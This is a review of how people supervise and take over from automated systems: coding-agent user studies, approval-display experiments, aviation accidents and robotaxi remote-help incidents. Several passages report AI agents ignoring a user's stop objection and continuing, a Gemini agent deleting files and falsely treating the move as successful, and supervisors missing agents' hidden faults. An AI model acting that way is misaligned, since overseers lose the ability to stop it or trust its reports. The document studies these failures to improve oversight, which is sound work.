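In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults, so they knew which ones people missed. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a fault that the checks did not detect in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

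Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent in general terms to check its work.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should come to zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Across all the tasks, participants ran a test that exposed the fault in 35 cases. In five of those they did not recognise what the result meant, and in four others they recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

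Skill at the underlying work seemed to matter, as Bainbridge would have expected. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The experiment also provides weak evidence that complacency returns quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, an agent that rarely fails will give its supervisor few reminders to look closely.

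Better displays do not reliably solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display with 12 people. It listed a web agent's assumptions and showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Participants judged 77% of results correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, but the difference is too small to mean much with so few people. When they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The green ticks may have reassured them, because the new display also ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly judged to be met.

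### Approving the wrong action and refusing the right one

A supervisor can also do harm by blocking an agent that is working correctly, but most of these studies do not measure this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) counted both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Each of 80 volunteers was asked to approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent asked to send a file with an ordinary name, but several steps earlier it had copied the full invoices into that file.

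Each participant used one of four displays, which gave progressively more help in spotting such a problem.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the action's effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

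People who saw only a short description, as in many current products, approved more than half of the unsafe requests. People who saw more information approved substantially fewer, but they took longer and refused slightly more safe requests. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance.

The trade-off changes when unsafe requests are rare. If an agent made 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, and reviewers behaved as they did in the experiment, those given the short description would stop 45 unsafe requests and refuse about 825 safe ones. Those given the summary would stop 76 and refuse about 1,400. The summary would therefore lead reviewers to refuse roughly 19 more safe requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped, which is worthwhile if the unsafe request would have leaked customers' invoices but not if it would have misnamed a file. Half the requests the volunteers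 saw were unsafe, so real reviewers would probably be less suspicious, refusing fewer safe requests and missing more unsafe ones.

People can also spoil a task by stepping in too early. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents under different settings for human participation, examined 13 tasks that succeeded under one setting and failed under another. An AI judge attributed seven of the failures to premature intervention, six to redundant or distracting input, and none to misleading advice. The audit covered only tasks that got worse, so it doesn't show whether the extra participation helped overall.

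Oversight can also help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people could watch a web agent and approve or veto its actions. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, this helped them avoid manipulative page designs but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

### When the interruption comes too late

In experiments the task usually pauses for the supervisor, but public incidents show what can happen when it doesn't. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 cases in which a coding agent did something its user had not expected. No user reported noticing the problem before the action began, and 16 noticed only after it had done damage. Stopping the agent often prevented its next step but left files in a state that the user could not trust. Yan chose cases with detailed records of something going wrong, so the sample cannot show how often users catch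 a problem in time.

A timely objection does not always work either. In 25 of the 42 incidents where Wang and colleagues found that an attempted intervention had failed, the agent received the user's objection but carried on, or even did more of what the user had objected to. In the other 17, people could not regain control or stop the effects. Faster supervisors would not have prevented these failures, because the stop command did not work.

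### What drivers and doctors can and cannot show

Driving experiments measure takeovers that last seconds, by people who already know how to drive and can see the road. An engineer who takes over from a coding agent may have to read hundreds of steps and may never have seen the code. The takeover times from driving therefore don't apply to coding agents, but the difference between responding and understanding probably does, because it also appeared in Endsley and Kiris's navigation task, which involved no steering.

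An engineer has an advantage over a driver because many agents can pause. A car at 70 mph has to keep driving or find somewhere to stop, but a coding agent working on its own copy of the files can wait until morning. The web shop's database is more like the car, because customers keep sending requests while the engineer reads.

Simulator drivers also expect to take over. Eriksson and Stanton's participants got a request roughly every 40 seconds, while an engineer might wait weeks for an agent to need help. Simulator studies may therefore underestimate how long a real supervisor takes to notice and respond, although an on-call engineer who gets a loud page may do better than one who is supposed to be watching a screen.

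Unlike a driver, who controls one car, a supervisor may have several agents to manage. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool that helps people keep track of several coding agents at once. With it, 14 of 16 participants finished all six assigned jobs, compared with 8 of 16 without it, and they ran about one more agent at a time. This shows that a good display can increase how much one person supervises in normal conditions, but not what happens when several agents need rescuing at once. Simultaneous requests for help have overloaded remote helpers for robotaxis.

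The hospital study is closer to the situation of an engineer who inherits a half-finished task, because the main difficulty in both is passing on what has happened and what remains to be done. But the hospital handoffs were scheduled, took place between doctors with similar training, and did not happen because the outgoing doctor was failing. A failing agent may be wrong about the facts it has to pass on. The Gemini agent that destroyed a user's files treated its attempt to move them as successful, so it could have completed all five parts of an I-PASS handoff and still directed its successor to a folder that did not exist.

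Asking the incoming engineer to repeat the main points would not catch that kind of error, since the engineer and the agent would agree on the same false account. The engineer would have to check the agent's account against the files. None of these experiments on AI supervisors measured how long people need for that check, or how often they skip it when a service is already failing.

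## Aviation accident reports on conflicting or abrupt takeovers

A crew taking over from a failing system in flight may have only seconds to check what the pilots can still trust. Flight recorders capture those seconds, including the pilots' control inputs and cockpit sounds.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit, with the less experienced one flying. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flying copilot announced that he had the controls. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

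The copilots took over the controls with very little information. The flight computers had detected a sudden fall in measured speed, using a check designed to catch blocked probes, but the pilots' screens showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and not the cause. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. Both copilots noticed a problem with the speed readings within about ten seconds, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They had practised it in a simulator some months earlier, but in a scenario without all these messages.

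The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough. The aircraft was approaching a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. An A330's computers normally prevent this even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but they had stopped doing so when they rejected the speed readings. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound continuously. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, but the copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling up.

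His colleague also tried to help by switching the flying copilot's display to another source of speed data. The original source was about to recover, so the switch left the flying copilot without a valid speed reading for longer.

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. BEA gives several possible reasons. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected. In earlier incidents, crews had tended to treat stall warnings as false. Guidance bars on the display had disappeared and come back, and now pointed nose-up. The copilots had noticed the loss of airspeed readings and the climb but had not understood what these meant together, much like the participants in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment.

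### A warning that stopped as the stall got worse

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The warning stopped within seconds, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

The warning relied on sensors that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, and they need enough airflow to work. To avoid false alarms, the system discarded their readings whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. In the stall, the air was meeting the aircraft at more than 40 degrees, and the speed probes, which face forward, registered very little. The warning then worked backwards:

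- If the copilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the sensor readings became valid again and the warning started.
- If he raised the nose, the measured speed fell and the warning stopped.

So the alarm sounded when the pilots correctly lowered the nose and stopped when they raised it. At least twice, the copilot seems to have reacted to the returning warning by pulling the nose up.

The on-and-off warning also made the captain's task harder. He had not seen the climb, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. He needed to ask what had happened but had no time. BEA thinks it was probably too late to save the aircraft by then, so the confusing warning better explains why the crew failed to diagnose the stall than why the aircraft stalled.

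A much smaller intervention would probably have been enough at the start. The copilots could have kept the wings level, restored the thrust and waited for the probes to clear. Even with reduced protection, the computers kept the aircraft nearly level unless a pilot moved the stick forward or back, and the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Doing nothing would not have been safe for long, because the engines were producing slightly too little thrust to hold the speed.

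### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Zurich's control centre was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes a controller working alone at two workstations. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the direct telephone lines to other centres, and he was busy with a delayed Airbus. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times, but could not get through.

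Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. It first alerts the crew to traffic. If a collision still looks likely about 35 seconds before it would happen, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an order to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

| Seconds before collision | Event |
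|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them |
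| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev, still descending, to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second call cut this discussion short. He was repeating his instruction because nobody had acknowledged it, but the crew took the call as confirmation that they should descend. He also told them that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus.

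Either intervention would probably have worked without the other. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The controller gave his instruction about a minute too late to maintain the required separation, but the aircraft collided because he and TCAS both intervened. The case closely fits Leveson's theory of conflicting controllers, since TCAS had no data on the controller's instruction and no automatic link passed the TCAS orders to him.

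### Which order takes precedence

The Tupolev crew's choice was easier to defend under the rules of 2002 than it would be now. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described controllers' instructions as among the most important means of avoiding a collision. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, let pilots use their best judgement, while another ICAO text warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory. European guidance from 1998 already told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller. The manufacturer's guide gave the same instruction but called TCAS a backup to air traffic control.

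The two crews' training also differed. The Boeing pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator. The Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS, and the company said its pilots had never experienced a real TCAS event.

BFU concluded that the only workable procedure was for the crew to follow the advisory immediately and then report it to the controller. ICAO later clarified its rules along these lines. Unless a resolution advisory would endanger the aircraft, pilots must follow it even if a controller has told them to do something else, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

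Giving TCAS precedence at that moment makes sense because it coordinates both aircraft, while the Zurich controller was instructing only one. Its information was also more current, since it recalculated the danger every second and his radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. When he told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, the Boeing had already left that height. The rule also works even if nobody hears a radio call. Under the older ICAO procedures, a controller had to stop giving conflicting instructions once a pilot reported an advisory, which could not help if the controller didn't hear the report.

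An order that takes precedence is still ineffective if a crew ignores it. The TCAS version on both aircraft could reverse its orders when the situation changed, but in this case it only strengthened the original ones. The Boeing crew followed its orders correctly but collided with an aircraft that was doing the opposite of what TCAS had ordered.

### The 737 MAX safeguard

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, an automatic safeguard intervened when the pilots were already flying the aircraft. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) reports that Boeing had fitted the aircraft with larger engines, which would have made it unstable in some rare conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the air was meeting the wings at too steep an angle.

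Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty sensor. The aircraft's MCAS software took data only from this sensor, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft did not need rescuing from a stall. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on their control columns, but soon after they released the switches it pushed the nose down again, because the sensor was still giving the same false reading. The pilots eventually lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

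Repetition made the fault so dangerous. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing, following official guidance, had assumed pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had also not examined what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake several times in a row. Its safety analysis had rated a false activation as "major", well below "catastrophic", and investigators found that this rating relied on incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond.

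The same aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight. That crew switched off the electric motor through which MCAS moved the tail, and they landed safely. Because the aircraft and the faulty sensor were the same, this is unusually good evidence of what would have happened without the safeguard. But the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete, nobody fixed the fault before the next flight, and the next crew took off without being told how the earlier one had dealt with it.

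On 10 March 2019, MCAS again acted on false sensor data, this time on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. Albright, a pilot, worries that blaming the design will distract from the need for better pilot training. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) lists training, design and maintenance among the causes investigators identified. Still, even a better-trained crew would have had to defend the aircraft against a safeguard that should not have activated.

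Boeing changed the software so that MCAS activates only if both of the aircraft's sensors agree, which means a single bad sensor can no longer trigger it. MCAS also now activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also overrides the pilot, and it has a long record of saving lives. It stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, which can happen when a pilot is disoriented, is absorbed in another task, or has blacked out in a tight turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

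Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity until the way ahead is clear. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

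Three design choices limit the harm it can do. The first is to act at the last moment. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, and nearly all of them pull up in time. As an invented example, suppose that pilots make 10,000 such dives and would fail to pull up in five. A system that took over ten seconds before impact might interrupt 500 dives, 495 of them needlessly. One that waited until the last point at which it could recover the aircraft might interrupt only six and save the same five pilots. Waiting would raise the share of interventions in which the pilot would have failed, which is the failure rate in the break-even formula for AI critics, from 1% to 83%.

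Auto GCAS also acts briefly and then returns control. *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* reports that the system prompts the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. Pilots can also override it, according to Defence Blog. A needless activation therefore causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing, whereas the original MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

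*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, published by AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Before that, according to Air Combat Command, the laboratory had tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. The saves are better evidence than most success stories because it is fairly clear that an unconscious pilot in a dive would have crashed. But a list of saves leaves out needless activations and recoveries that came too late. AFRL's estimate that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes is a developer's forecast.

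Waiting until the last moment is possible here because a computer can calculate when that moment is, and because pulling up is nearly always the right response. With a failing database, there is no such moment to calculate, and the right repair may depend on the fault.

### What one investigation can establish

A single accident is enough to prove that a dangerous interaction is possible. The recorders from Air France 447 lay 3,900 metres underwater for almost two years. Once recovered, they yielded about 1,300 kinds of measurement and two hours of cockpit sound, which let investigators match the pilots' stick movements with when the stall warning started and stopped. At Überlingen, the crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's had stored some of the same data. In *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) expanded on the official reconstruction,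 beginning with a more detailed timeline from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller.

Recorders give much weaker evidence of what people were thinking. BEA could not establish whether the Air France copilots failed to notice the stall warning or heard it and did not believe it. When the second copilot briefly took control, the first took it back almost at once without saying so, and the investigators could not explain why. The recorder had not stored the speed shown on the flying copilot's display. On each of these points the report offers possibilities, and a reader who knows how the flight ended may find one more convincing than the evidence warrants.

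One accident also cannot show how often a takeover goes wrong. For that, BEA had to look at earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their speed readings. Those crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, yet their aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths. Skipping the manoeuvre therefore cannot by itself explain the crash of Air France 447, although it might look decisive to someone who had studied only that flight.

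The safe outcomes of the earlier flights also led Air France, Airbus and the regulators to believe, wrongly, that the existing procedure kept the risk under control. They worked on replacing the probes but did not examine why crews repeatedly failed to apply the procedure.

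## Robotaxi records: remote helpers and automatic stops

Companies that run robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have far more evidence to study than an air accident investigator, who usually has one crash and a few earlier flights to compare it with. Robotaxis log every trip and regularly send requests for help to people in distant offices. In February 2026, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, had about 70 of these helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. But the companies publish little of their data, so the public record consists mostly of rescues that went wrong.

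### Advising a car and driving it

In *remote assistance*, a person gives the car information or advice while its software keeps driving. In *remote driving*, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a wireless link. A request for advice is an escalation that leaves the software in control, whereas remote driving is a handoff.

US senator Edward Markey put the same questions to seven companies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told him that its helpers can only advise and that a truck will pull over by itself if nobody answers. Waymo's letter describes helpers who do not watch any particular car. The software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed, and any free helper answers, on average within seconds. The software can reject the advice, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before a helper replies.

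Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

Bad advice from a remote helper can still do harm, but the car's software continues to brake for obstacles. A remote driver's mistake moves the car directly, and any delay on the link makes mistakes more likely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 9 mph, a car travels about 1.2 metres in that time. Waymo says its typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines.

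These figures cover only the time a signal takes to travel. A helper also has to become available, look at the scene and understand it, which took far longer in the worst recorded case.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote helper to confirm before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

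Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, leaving some stopped in junctions and traffic lanes while they waited for answers. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Wang's figure counts stops, and one car may have stopped several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

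At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. SFCTA reports that they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes.

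Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline as well. So the blackout led to a common-cause failure of two safeguards. Cars could not get an answer from the helpers, and the emergency services could not get through to ask Waymo to move the cars. The blackout also made each stopped car more harmful, because the streets were already congested and fire crews needed to use them.

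Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw no sign of a software fault in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". In its first statement, published in a San Francisco Standard article that LightSource reposted, Waymo also blamed the outage's effect on local connectivity. In its later account, it mentioned only the backlog. The remedy depends on whether connectivity was part of the problem, because adding remote helpers would not help cars that cannot connect to them.

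The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered two other possibilities. The cars may have rejected the helpers' suggestions, or Waymo may have managed the queue badly, which can make delays grow beyond what a shortage of helpers alone would cause. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A helper who answers requests in the order they arrive may therefore spend time on a car that cannot move until somebody frees the one in front.

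Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives took responsibility for the poor communication. They said the company had set up a line that stays open during large events, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems. A letter from CPUC (2026) shows that Waymo also supplied more information on keeping riders safe during disruptions, after the state regulator's staff requested it.

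The most important change was to the cars. Waymo can now tell the whole fleet that a region has lost power, so a car at a dark signal does not need to contact a helper. This keeps helpers from being overloaded, but it also removes a safeguard. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes a choice between playing it safe, which may obstruct traffic, and driving through so that other cars can move. The change is an improvement unless the helpers' checks had been preventing many dangerous crossings, and Waymo has not said how often they did.

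### Why staffing for average demand fails

A hypothetical fleet shows how a company can have more than enough helpers on every ordinary day and far too few in a blackout. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and 10 helpers, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds. On an ordinary day, each car needs an answer once every two hours:

requests = 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 an hour

work = 500 × 30 seconds ≈ 4.2 hours of work in each hour

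On average, about four helpers are busy and six are free, so the company might even consider cutting staff.

When the power fails, each car reaches a dark traffic signal after every five minutes of driving and waits there until a helper answers. Ten helpers can answer 20 requests a minute. If all 1,000 cars send their first request at the same time, the last car waits 50 minutes.

The queue does not clear after that, because each car that moves off reaches another dark signal five minutes later. With 20 answers a minute shared among 1,000 cars, each car gets one answer every 50 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes driving and 45 waiting, so about 900 cars are stopped at any moment.

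| Helpers | Where cars request help | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Every dark signal | 45 minutes | 900 |
| 20 | Every dark signal | 20 minutes | 800 |
| 10 | Every second dark signal | 40 minutes | 800 |
| 10 | One dark signal in 20 | About 30 seconds | About 5 |

Doubling the staff leaves 800 cars stuck, and halving the requests is no better. If requests didn't fall, the company would need about 90 helpers to keep up. But the original 10 can keep up if cars request help at fewer than about one dark signal in ten. Waymo's change to its cars also works by reducing requests.

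Average demand is a poor guide to how many remote helpers a robotaxi fleet needs, because requests don't always arrive independently. On an ordinary day, one car meets a badly parked lorry while another meets a road closure across town, and the requests are spread over the hour. In a blackout, every car needs the same helpers at once.

The example leaves out two features of real fleets. Waymo's software usually resolves a request for help on its own before a helper answers, which would shorten the queue, but stopped cars block one another, which would lengthen it.

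### A wrong answer about a school bus

Help came too late in the blackout, but in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, it came within a normal time and was wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An oncoming Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, and then the helper answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. There was no crash.

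This looks like a disruption, because the car was obeying the law until the answer arrived, though the software might have driven on without one, as Waymo's cars had done at other school buses a few months earlier. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, traces those earlier cases to a feature meant to keep robotaxis from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software change in August 2025, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to make room. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions. In November it updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying still.

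The January case came after that update, and NTSB has not explained why the helper got the answer wrong. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection had left the helper with an outdated picture. A normal delay is unlikely to explain the error, because the bus was standing with its stop arms out and would have looked the same a fraction of a second earlier. The helper may also have had a poor camera view, looked too quickly or been asked a confusing question.

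Markey's office also uses the case to question the industry's main reassurance about remote assistance, that the software will ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's letter gives an example of this protection working, in which a car delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. That car could check the advice against its own sensor data. In Austin, the helper gave the car false information about the bus, which a check for obstacles in its path would not necessarily have exposed. Whatever made the car need help may also have kept it from catching the helper's mistake.

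Reports of Waymo cars passing school buses continued, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the November 2025 update fixed the problem (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. The investigation opened on 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). It will look for the causes of the incidents after the update, which may show how many involved a helper. So far, investigators have published the question put to the helper and the helper's answer only for the Austin case.

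St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, while Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. In January, Waymo's safety chief said that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and do so better than human drivers (Education Week, 2026). Human drivers set a low standard. The other five vehicles that passed the Austin bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that estimated 39.3 million illegal passes in the United States in one year.

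Most illegal passes end without a collision, so a few dozen passes without one cannot show that a robotaxi's passes are any safer than a human driver's.

### Three crashes under remote driving

Tesla's reports to NHTSA describe three crashes that happened while an operator was driving the car remotely. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* gives the details:

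- **Austin, July 2025:** The software would not move the car forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- **Austin, January 2026:** The safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph.
- **Houston, May 2026:** The car had stopped on a dead-end street. While getting it out, the operator drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

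The Houston crash caused minor damage and no injuries. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither of the Austin cars had passengers. All three crashes happened at speeds within Tesla's 10 mph limit, so the limit probably made them less severe but did not prevent them, and a lower speed would not have made the stump in Houston easier to see.

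Each car was stuck but undamaged before the rescue. A car waiting on a dead-end street for an employee to fetch it does little harm, so the Houston rescue was almost certainly worse than waiting. The same risk might have been worth taking in San Francisco, where a stationary car was holding up an ambulance and a bump at 9 mph would have been less harmful than the delay. A remote driver, if one was free, would have been valuable even if they could have moved only some of the 63 cars that people retrieved by hand.

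Waymo has built a much more limited tool for such cases. A specially trained helper can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at a fixed angle, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is bound to be true, because interventions that go well do not produce crash reports. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take over, so the number of successful interventions for each crash is unknown.

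Three of Tesla's 22 crash reports involve remote driving, although Tesla calls it rare and the distances must be short. This suggests that remote operators crash much more often per mile than the software does. But they take over only where the software has already failed, often in awkward spots near kerbs and barriers, and the software might have crashed there too if it had kept trying.

The two Austin crashes became public in May 2026, when Tesla stopped asking NHTSA to keep its descriptions confidential. In February, Markey had asked Tesla to describe every crash in which remote help had played a part. Tesla's reply in March mentioned neither crash and withheld some answers as trade secrets.

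### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

A robotaxi that cannot reach a helper, or has no time to wait for one, relies on an automatic fallback such as stopping or pulling over. A crash involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did the most to show the danger of these fallbacks.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the road, so the car drove towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

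The human driver caused the original accident, and the Cruise car had very little time to avoid the second impact. But the car had already stopped before it pulled over, and if it had stayed there, it would not have dragged the woman. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

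Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a minor collision, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another. Cruise's fallback worked as programmed, but it relied on the software's description of the crash, which was wrong. The Gemini agent's attempt to recover a user's lost files failed for the same reason.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and changed it so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind. In its recall report, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks. A test programme of a few million miles could easily miss the fault.

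Neither stopping nor pulling over is always safe. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while many of Waymo's cars in the blackout should have moved out of the way. Smith writes that a car should arguably lose its classification as able to manage without a human driver if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. School Bus Fleet reports that a police officer in Austin had to leave the response to a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo car.

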